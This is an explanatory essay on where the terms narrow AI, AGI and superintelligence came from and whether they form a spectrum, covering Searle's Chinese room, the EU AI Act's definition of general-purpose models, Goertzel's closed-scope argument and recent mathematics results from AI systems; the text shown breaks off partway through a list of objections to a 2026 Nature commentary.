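# Narrow AI, Strong AI and Superintelligence: Whether They Form a Spectrum, and Whether the Upper End Is Theoretical or Near

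## Where the three terms came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. Writers commonly sort these machines into three classes. Narrow AI, also called weak AI or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), does a specific set of tasks, and its competence does not carry over to very different ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people also call strong AI, matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Few people dispute that chess programs and spam filters are narrow AI. People disagree about whether AGI exists yet, and hardly anyone claims that superintelligence does.

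The names come from a mathematician, a philosopher, a physicist worried about an arms race, a futurist and two editors who needed a book title. These people were asking different questions over about forty years, so although the names look like a set, no one person drew them up as a scale.

### The original aim, and the retreat from it

The founders of the field did not need a separate term for general intelligence, because that was what they meant by AI. According to the roboticist Brooks in *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence*, most historians credit the phrase "artificial intelligence" to the computer scientist John McCarthy. It appears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), a funding request that McCarthy wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten men for two months in the summer of 1956.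 They worked from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The machines were to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The four men thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They saw the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than slow computers.

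Researchers tried to write such programs. An early and famous one was the General Problem Solver, which Pennachin and Goertzel describe in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. It split a goal into subgoals, and split those again until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb to handle. This worked on the Towers of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between pegs) and on sums in which letters stand for digits. But the program learned nothing from solving them, and Pennachin and Goertzel doubt that such puzzles count as general problems. Doug Lenat began Cyc in the mid-1980s to give a program knowledge. Trained staff typed common sense into a database, one logical statement at a time. This was an enormous job, and the project drifted towards being a useful database with a specialised reasoning engine attached. Japan's Fifth Generation project also tried to put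 all the pieces of such a program together, but failed.

Mainstream AI turned from the original goal of general intelligence to single-domain problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), an online introduction that the Temple University researcher Pei Wang still updates. Wang attributes the shift partly to the recognised difficulty of the original goal. The founders' optimistic forecasts also contributed. Programs built for a single job became very good at it, but general intelligence became slightly disreputable as a research topic. Pennachin and Goertzel complained in the 2000s that colleagues treated it like building a perpetual motion machine.

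The retreat rested on a belief, which many researchers still held, that solving enough small problems separately would eventually produce a mind. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this only partly true. In their view, the best way to build one faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. If they are right, building many excellent narrow programs may not bring researchers much closer to a general one.

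### Who coined what

The top of the scale was named first, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician Irving John Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such machines to design their own successors. Good thought the survival of humanity depended on building one early. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that guess has held up fairly well. His definition covers machines that far surpass people, but doesn't mention a stage at which machines equal them.

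The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" fifteen years later, in 1980, as names for two claims about computers. The weak claim is that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and the strong claim is that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Searle accepted the weak claim and attacked the strong one with a thought experiment about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Strong AI in Searle's sense doesn't depend on performance, so a program that beat every human at everything would not qualify if it understood nothing, and a program with limited abilities would qualify if it had a mind.

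The term "artificial general intelligence" appears in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race and destabilize nuclear deterrence. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, needed a term for AI that could run the whole military and industrial system. He defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace a human intelligence in practically any phase of industrial or military work, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious, so his definition doesn't depend on Searle's question. He focused on whether they could replace people because people get tired, go home and sometimes refuse to fight, which had always restrained war.

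Gubrud knew the literature on superhuman machines and cites the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had quoted Good's definition when discussing what superhuman intelligence would imply. This links Good's machine to the first known use of "AGI", although Gubrud's paper had little influence on how the term later spread.

"Narrow AI" is harder to date. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did much to spread the term, wrote in Goertzel (2007) that he thought he had taken it from the futurist and inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, Kurzweil paired it with "strong AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. In this pairing, "strong" describes ability and no longer has Searle's meaning.

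That muddle is one reason why "AGI" caught on. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. "Strong AI" was also unsuitable because Searle had already given it a technical meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude about programs like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he liked it better than the alternatives, and it usefully echoed the "general intelligence" that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years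 later.

Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang dates it to 2006. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, according to Wang, and a regular conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Many of these researchers saw AGI as the original AI of 1955, with "general" added because people working on single problems had taken over the old name. So "narrow AI" began as AGI researchers' label for everyone else's work, which they defined by what it lacked.

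### How the coinages became a ladder

Gubrud and Kurzweil each put machines that equal people and machines that surpass them into one class. Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) did the same, describing the goal as intelligence comparable to that of humans and "ultimately perhaps greater". Later writers split this class in two. They kept "AGI" for machines level with people and used "superintelligence", the successor to Good's "ultraintelligent machine", for anything well above that. They then added a lowest level, "narrow AI", which AGI researchers had used as a contrasting term, and abbreviated it "ANI" to match "AGI".

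The ladder of three terms is now common in policy writing. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures-research group, uses it in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations. Glenn writes that international bodies have agreed principles for artificial narrow intelligence but have paid little attention to the starting conditions for AGI, which will determine whether artificial superintelligence benefits humanity. In this version the rungs are also stages in time, each growing out of the last. That is a contestable forecast, and readers can easily absorb it with the vocabulary without noticing that it is a claim.

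The ladder also combines two different measurements. The step from narrow to general concerns breadth, meaning how many sorts of task a system can do. The step from general to super mostly concerns how well it does them. A single machine can score very differently on the two. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes systems such as Deep Blue and AlphaFold, a program that outdoes all human scientists at predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, as a narrow version of superhuman intelligence. These systems rank at the bottom for breadth but at the top for performance in their one field. The ladder leaves out Searle's question entirely, although its middle rung still takes the name "strong" from him.

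### Training, pre-training and benchmarks

All three terms predate the systems people now apply them to. Since then, developers have moved from writing rules by hand, as programmers did for the General Problem Solver, to mostly training systems on data.

Suppose a clinic wants software that can tell dangerous moles from harmless ones. Developers collect, say, 100,000 photographs of moles, each labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. They set up a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that start at random values. The network takes in a photograph and outputs a probability that the mole is dangerous. A second formula, the loss function, converts the gap between that probability and the doctor's diagnosis into a single number, which is large when the network is badly wrong. The training algorithm then calculates which direction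 of change in each parameter would make the loss smaller, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. After many rounds of this, the developers test the network on photographs they had kept out of training.

The product may be better than most doctors at this one job, but it can't do any other. If it is given a chest X-ray, it will still put out a probability that the X-ray is a dangerous mole. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) treats this as typical of narrow AI, in that a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system to make it work well again after a small change in context or task.

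Pre-training uses the same method on different data. An enormous general body of text replaces the labelled photographs, and the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word) replaces the doctor's verdict. At each position the network assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and the loss is −log *p*. If *p* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if *p* is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The data can be so large because the text already contains the next word, so nobody has to label anything. The text includes chemistry, case law, French novels and computer code, so the network can only reduce its average loss by picking up regularities in all of them. The result is a large language model (LLM).

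After pre-training alone, an LLM only continues text. If asked a question, it may well produce five more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pre-trained parameters and uses much less data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to assign billing codes to discharge letters, which makes it more specialized. Companies that make chat assistants fine-tune models to follow instructions in general. They train them on examples of requests with good responses, people's ratings of competing answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

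The mole classifier's developers chose its task before training it. An LLM gets most of its training first, and a user later describes the task in a sentence. It may be a task that no developer had thought of. This difference in order is the important one for the three terms. "Narrow AI" came into use when, as Goertzel says, every AI system in practical use was plainly narrow and no serious researcher claimed otherwise. Researchers now disagree about whether "narrow" fits an LLM.

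They argue about it largely using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as a thousand exam questions with an answer key, or a collection of software bugs with a test that shows whether a repair works. Because everyone runs the same tasks, the scores can be compared across systems and years, and between machines and people. But a high score may reflect memory if the questions have leaked into the training data, and a benchmark no longer separates the leading systems once they all score near the maximum. The main problem for judging generality is that no list of tasks covers everything a general system is supposed to do, whereas the held-back mole photographs test everything the mole classifier is for. Concluding from a high score that a system is general therefore always requires further argument.

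The history leaves two questions open. The first is whether narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence differ in degree, so that more data, computing power and training could turn one into the next, or in kind, so that a narrow system lacks something these can't supply. The second is whether AGI and superintelligence are remote, and perhaps only ever theoretical, or near enough that people working today will have to deal with them.

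## Narrow AI, and whether a language model is an example

Goertzel defines narrow AI mostly by its shortcomings. A narrow system, on his account, is intelligent only at a specific set of tasks. It can't generalize what it has learned to contexts very different from those it has seen, or interpret its task flexibly in light of the wider world.

He means this as a rough guide, and each shortcoming comes in degrees. Goertzel points out that people don't have unlimited generality either. Human minds devote part of their limited capacity to specialised jobs, and any real system will be hopelessly slow at learning some things. Whether a borderline system counts as narrow therefore has to be argued, and LLMs are the borderline case that people argue about most.

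### From a calculator to AlphaFold

A pocket calculator has all three shortcomings. It only does arithmetic. It has never learned anything, so it has nothing to carry over to a new context. If somebody splitting a restaurant bill types 800 instead of 80, the calculator divides 800. But hardly anyone would call it AI, so a machine can fit the description of narrowness without being intelligent. Goertzel accepts that the boundary between AI and other methods is blurry. Most researchers don't count linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) as AI, and he considers nonlinear regression borderline.

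Deep Blue is the textbook example of narrow AI. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* classes it as a "reactive machine", a system that has no memory of earlier outcomes and works only from current data. Deep Blue analysed the pieces on the board and predicted the probable outcome of each move. It could only play chess, and its engineers would have needed to write a different program for it to play even draughts. It also couldn't interpret its task flexibly, so it would have played against a nervous eight-year-old exactly as it did against Garry Kasparov.

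AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is harder to classify because the name refers to both a training method and the networks it produces. In this method, a neural network starts with only the rules of a game, plays against itself millions of times, and adjusts its parameters to favour the moves that led to wins. The method worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with little change, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network can't play Go and gains nothing from the Go network's training. Each trained network is therefore as narrow as Deep Blue on all three counts, although the method is fairly general within board games. A person still had to supply the rules of each new game and start the training again, which is the sort of human reconfiguration that Goertzel regards as typical of narrow AI.

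AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. It has shown a little transfer. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on single protein chains, and other researchers found that it could often predict how two chains fitted together if they were joined with an artificial linker. But that problem is closely related to the original one, and AlphaFold can't predict the weather or even explain what a protein does. It can't interpret its task either. Biologists use its output to look for drugs, study diseases and design enzymes, but AlphaFold does the same task for all these uses, and the biologists do all the reinterpreting.

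### ChatGPT and "the single task of text-based chat"

In its explainer, IBM classifies ChatGPT as narrow AI, the same class as Deep Blue, because ChatGPT is limited to "the single task of text-based chat". The explainer describes narrow AI as the only kind that exists and superintelligence as "strictly theoretical". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) says that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, along with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, although some disagree. It doesn't cite a survey for this. The paper also defines a narrow system as one that performs a single narrow function at human level or better, and it isn't obvious what ChatGPT's single function would be.

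Chat, which IBM treats as a single task, is a channel through which people set many different tasks. A solicitor who dealt with clients only by letter would still draft wills, contest parking fines and advise on divorces. IBM's description is also out of date, since ChatGPT has accepted pictures and speech for years.

A better argument for IBM's conclusion is that developers pre-train an LLM only to predict the next word, so that may be its one task. But the training objective only determines how developers score the output. The abilities the network needs to score well depend on the training data. If the data includes German sentences followed by their English translations, and columns of figures followed by their totals, the network needs some ability to translate and do addition in order to predict the text well.

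The mole classifier from the previous section could use exactly the same loss formula as an LLM. The classifier came out narrow and the LLM broad because of their training examples, which covered a single question for the classifier and millions of different questions for the LLM.

The European Commission had to settle this point for legal reasons, and its answer conflicts with IBM's reasoning. According to its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers about the EU's AI law, a model limited to one medium, such as text, can still have significant generality if the medium is flexible enough.

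IBM's definition of AGI also gives a reason to question its classification of ChatGPT as narrow AI. IBM says a general system can use what it has learned to accomplish new tasks in a different context, without people having to train the underlying model. It contrasts this with the Siri of 2011, which recognised a set of highly specific statements until people extended it. By that standard, ChatGPT differs from Siri much more than their shared label suggests, because a user can describe a new task in a sentence and often get a competent result. To meet the rest of IBM's definition, ChatGPT would still have to do every intellectual task that a human can.

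An LLM isn't tied to a specific set of tasks the way Deep Blue was. It can also interpret a task flexibly, up to a point. If someone asks a current model to shorten a text, it will usually cut a eulogy and an insurance policy quite differently, without being told what matters in each. Goertzel found clear limits to this flexibility in 2023. GPT-4 kept giving him wrong factors for a large number and never concluded that it couldn't factor numbers of that size.

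ChatGPT could do many tasks, but specialised systems often did them better. Goertzel quotes a March 2023 assessment in which it won only 34 of 151 comparisons on language tasks, mostly losing to systems that developers had specialised for the task. Narrow systems, by contrast, typically perform well on a small range of tasks. The current dispute is over transfer, meaning whether an LLM can handle contexts very different from anything in its training data.

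### Goertzel's fence

Goertzel considers LLMs narrow, and his case is much stronger than IBM's. He agrees that they cover more ground than any individual human mind, but he calls them "closed-scope AI" because their abilities belong to a fixed range of tasks and don't extend to contexts very different from those inside the range. An LLM's range is some subset of the tasks exemplified on the internet when its developers collected the training data. Goertzel contrasts LLMs with people, who have invented many of those tasks within the past hundred years. His view fits with his "core AGI hypothesis" that building broad intelligence differs in kind from building narrow intelligence.

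His colleague Alexey Potapov gave the example of an image generator. It can draw a cat-dragon or glowing pink grass even if neither was in its training data, because it can blend visual features that were. Potapov expected it to fail at drawing a spaceship using a planet's gravity to change course, unless its training data included such pictures. Working out what the manoeuvre looks like requires several steps of reasoning about how ships and gravity behave, which blending features can't replace.

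A model would refute Goertzel's claim if it did well at something its data did not exemplify, without a person supplying the missing step. But "exemplify" is ambiguous. If it means that the data contained the very problem and its answer, the claim was already false in 2023, when any chatbot could write a passable limerick about a particular person's broken boiler. If it means only that the data contained problems of the same general kind, such as theorems to prove, then the data exemplified almost anything a person could ask for, and the claim is irrefutable. It would also apply to nearly all mathematicians, since they see thousands of proofs before they produce one.

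The most interesting reading of the claim falls between these two and says that a model can use only the methods its training data show people using on that sort of problem. On this reading, the claim would be false if a model used a method from an unexpected area or devised a new one.

A cleaner test, in principle, would be to train a model only on text written before 1930, put a programming manual in its prompt, and ask it to write software. Success would be strong evidence against Goertzel's claim, because almost nothing written by then resembles a computer program. With an ordinary LLM, nobody can be quite sure what the trillions of words of training text included.

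An LLM can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. If a knitter invents a shorthand for patterns and types in five rows with their meanings, the model will often decode a sixth correctly, even though the shorthand didn't exist when its training ended. None of the model's parameters change. The examples are part of the input, and the network calculates its next-word probabilities from the whole input, so different examples lead to different behaviour.

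This refutes the idea that training fixes a list of tasks. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a model is limited to the kinds of task in its training data, because those data include many codes, abbreviations and worked examples, and decoding a new one is a similar task. What the model picked up is also lost when the conversation ends, unless other software stores it.

Goertzel reports a theoretical result by the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans that seems to go much further. Schuurmans showed that an existing LLM with an external memory could imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, using only prompts and without changing the model's parameters. So an LLM with enough memory can in principle carry out any computation if someone gives it the right program. Goertzel doubts that it can come up with the right program for an unfamiliar problem.

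In **reinforcement learning**, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This is a more serious problem for the closed-scope claim because the model no longer learns only from what people have written.

DeepMind's AlphaProof is a good example of narrow AI. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the developers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They then used reinforcement learning similar to AlphaZero's. When AlphaProof meets a hard problem, it generates millions of similar ones and learns from trying to solve them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved.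 A separate DeepMind program for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth.

AlphaProof is a narrow system because it works only on statements in Lean, so using reinforcement learning doesn't make a system general. But in 2025 DeepMind gave the olympiad problems to Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, to see how a model that wasn't specialised in mathematics would do. Deep Think solved five of the six. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told the newspaper that Deep Think can work faster than AlphaProof because it cites known theorems, as people do, whereas AlphaProof has to prove from scratch anything that isn't already in Lean.

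Olympiad problems are new each year, but contestants solve them with standard methods, so these results don't show a model inventing anything. They do count against another claim Goertzel made in 2023, that complex multi-step reasoning appeared to be fundamentally beyond LLMs. He can't easily exempt the newer models, because his claims cover LLMs with fine-tuning and added tools and exclude only future systems with radically new designs.

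New results in mathematics test more directly whether a language model can go beyond its training data, since nobody has published the answer to an open problem. Terence Tao and colleagues tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to The Dong-A Ilbo. An LLM writes many candidate solutions as computer code, the system keeps the best tenth, and the process starts again from those, tens of thousands of times. In most cases it rediscovered the best known solution, and in some it found a better one. Much of this success comes from the scoring and the number of attempts, but this kind of search can produce results that aren't in the model's training data.

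Borrowed methods are even better evidence. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, it used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. This was Schmitt's own account, and peer review was still pending.

Goertzel's claim therefore fails for mathematics as he worded it, because he tied the scope of an LLM to the state of human knowledge at the time of training. It may still hold in other fields, because a model can practise without limit on proofs, which a computer can mark, but no program can reliably mark a funeral speech or a merger. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that these abilities don't extend far beyond abstract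 fields such as mathematics and coding, so that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Goertzel's claim would then hold, but with a large exception for those abstract fields.

### Adding tools

An LLM on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues, perhaps with another request. This loop can run for hundreds of steps.

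There is no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI's definition stresses doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses that the LLM directs its own process and use of tools. By either definition, an agent is further from narrow AI than the model alone. It can call the calculator, and it could call a chess engine or AlphaFold, so it can use their narrow abilities without being limited to them. It also has to interpret its task in more detail, because the user states a goal and the agent works out the steps.

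Tools help with transfer by letting an agent look up facts that postdate its training, and try something, read the error message and try again. Retrying helps most when the error messages are clear, as they are in software.

In 2023 Goertzel called the agents of the time extremely simplistic. He thought that LLMs could design programs only for situations close to those in their training data, and that without better long-term memory they couldn't systematically pursue complex goals. His judgement on programming looks too pessimistic now. Schmitt's paper, for example, includes formal Lean proofs that he produced with Claude Code, a programming agent. But Goertzel was right that an agent doesn't form goals out of the rest of its life, as people do; someone assigns them. That is a real difference, but it concerns autonomy, and a system could lack autonomy without being narrow.

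### The legal version of the problem

EU lawmakers ran into the same difficulty when they wrote the AI Act. The Act mostly regulates AI according to what people use it for, so software that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than a spam filter, but an LLM has no particular use until somebody gives it one. The first draft had no rules for such models, and lawmakers added a category for them, the "general-purpose AI model", as generative AI spread.

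Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however the provider puts it on the market, and can be built into a variety of systems by other developers. The definition expressly includes models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the text itself. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before a market release.

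None of this tells a company how many tasks make a wide range. The Act's introductory recitals help a little, by treating any model with at least a billion parameters as general if its developers trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further. The Commission decided that it wasn't feasible to list the tasks that a general model must perform, and looked for something that companies could check easily. It settled on two conditions:

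- the developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train the model; and
- the model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The compute figure follows from the billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of data, so 10²³ operations correspond to roughly 17 trillion tokens for a model with 10⁹ parameters. The Commission first proposed 10²², as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records, but raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models in its sample were academic projects that the law wasn't meant to cover. The research group Epoch AI had still identified at least 201 models above the higher figure by mid-2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose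 AI model or not*. A separate threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP marks out the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk".

The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other medium gives them such a wide range of abilities. IBM takes nearly the opposite view, that text limits ChatGPT to a single task.

The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality. A model that only plays chess or only models the weather is outside the category, even if its developers used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. AlphaFold would presumably be outside for the same reason. A model that only transcribes speech, trained with the same compute, meets both conditions because its output is text, but the Commission still excludes it because transcription is a narrow task. Conversely, a model below the threshold can count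 as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The range of tasks therefore takes precedence when it conflicts with the numerical threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

An LLM specialised for one task, such as a hospital's billing, may still be general-purpose if it has kept its other abilities. Agents have no category of their own, but the European Commission says that they typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems, so the rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems can both apply.

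Of Goertzel's three shortcomings, only being tied to specific tasks can disqualify a model under the Act. The model doesn't have to cope with contexts very different from its training data, or match people at anything. A closed-scope system therefore qualifies if its scope is wide enough, and "general-purpose" in EU law requires much less than "general" in AGI. A model with a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, can qualify.

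## Strong AI and artificial general intelligence

Unlike AGI, strong AI in Searle's sense is a claim about minds, namely that a computer would have a mind solely because it ran the right program. Searle thought this claim was false, and philosophers have debated his argument since 1980.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips with Chinese writing on them. He finds the matching shapes in the book, follows the instructions and passes other shapes back. Unknown to him, the slips are questions and the shapes he returns are excellent answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he could do it for years without learning what any of the characters mean.

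Searle later tidied the argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program is purely formal. It specifies operations on symbols by their shape, whatever they mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about rice is about rice.
3. Operating on symbols by their shape is not enough, on its own, to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough, on its own, to have a mind.

Most of the dispute is over the third premise, which the Chinese room story supports. In the story, Searle has the whole program in front of him and still doesn't understand Chinese, so the program can't be sufficient for understanding.

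According to the "systems reply", the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and baskets. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply argue that if someone asked him in English what he liked to eat, he might say hamburgers, but if someone asked in Chinese, he would produce whatever the program dictated, perhaps the characters for dumplings, without knowing what he had said. That looks like two minds sharing one brain, in which case one mind's failure to understand Chinese is weak evidence about the other.

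According to the "robot reply", symbols alone lack meaning but can gain it through connections to the world. If the computer sits inside a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for rice can reliably appear when there is rice in front of it. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more meaningless shapes, and that some of the shapes he passed out would move the robot's arm without his knowing it. This is a fair answer to the robot reply on its own. It is weaker against the robot reply combined with the systems reply, on which the symbols mean something to the whole robot because of their links to actual rice, regardless of what the man knows.

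So the Chinese room is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts the third premise. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. But the replies don't establish that any program understands, only that a part's failure to understand doesn't settle whether the whole does.

Whoever is right, Searle's argument doesn't limit what a machine can do, since he assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument therefore can't show that AGI will never arrive, and building AGI wouldn't refute it. Searle also accepted that machines can have minds, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine that has one.

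### Three definitions of general intelligence

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, contains the best-known capability definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This is demanding because the systems must work with little supervision and outperform people, while most definitions only require them to match people. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so a system confined to a screen might not qualify. But the plural "systems" also makes the definition lax, since a thousand separate programs, each excellent at one job, could arguably meet it without any of them being general.

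The definition also makes intelligence depend on the labour market. Caring for an elderly man is economically valuable work when a care home pays someone to do it, but arguably not when his daughter does it unpaid. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

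In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. He judged intelligence instead by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it gets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a results page from the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

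A machine can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. Suppose a model does most office jobs better than the staff but needs a month of retraining on a million examples whenever a form changes. It might meet the Charter's definition but would fail Chollet's. A system that could learn any trade as fast as a good apprentice, but hadn't yet learned one, would meet Chollet's definition but not the Charter's.

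Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't mention humans at all. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it in words: intelligence measures an agent's ability to perform well in a large range of environments. Their formula, from 2007, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

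The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, or strictly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Noughts and crosses is one.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that no agent can earn more than 1 in total.
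- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other gets 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.25. A generalist that scores 0.6 in both gets (1/4 + 1/8) × 0.6 = 0.225. The specialist is rated as more intelligent, although it fails completely in one of the two environments. A generalist with the same score in both would need more than two-thirds to overtake it.

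The ranking also depends on the programming language, because a task's shortest program may be short in one language and long in another. In a language that swapped the two complexities, the same specialist would score 0.125 and lose to the generalist. Over the full, infinite set of environments, an agent that succeeds in only one can score no more than that environment's weight, so breadth usually raises the score. But combining breadth and performance into a single number still requires somebody to choose how much each counts.

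Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real system, because no method can calculate K for every environment, so its main use is theoretical. Hutter describes an ideal agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score, and reports that a practical approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being given the rules. He also thinks it more natural to measure intelligence than to classify agents as intelligent or not, because any cut-off would be arbitrary. On his view, a machine could move up the scale for decades without AGI arriving on any particular day.

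### The claim in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in *Nature*, that current LLMs have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. All four are academics at the University of California San Diego. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin and David Danks work on data science, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist.

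Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They acknowledge that there is no sharp test for this, so they sort the evidence into three increasingly difficult tiers, which Erika Johnson set out in an article for the university. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the leading LLMs have passed the first two tiers, and that the third is irrelevant because almost no human passes it. They have good evidence for the first tier. In a Turing test that other researchers at the university reported in March 2025, the judges took GPT-4.5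 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

Much of their case rejects proposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or master everything, since no person does. It doesn't have to work the way a brain does, and it doesn't have to exceed human ability, which would make it a superintelligence. Chen told the university that if individual humans have general intelligence, then current LLMs do too.

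But the comparison with individuals doesn't fit well with the starting definition of AGI, because no individual can do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Most people can't read Sanskrit, fly a helicopter or prove a theorem in topology. The conclusion that AGI has arrived is much easier to defend if the standard is what a typical person can do than if it is what humanity as a whole can do.

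Chen and colleagues go on to answer a series of objections:

- **LLMs don't understand the physical world.** Chen and colleagues reply that having a model of the world only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
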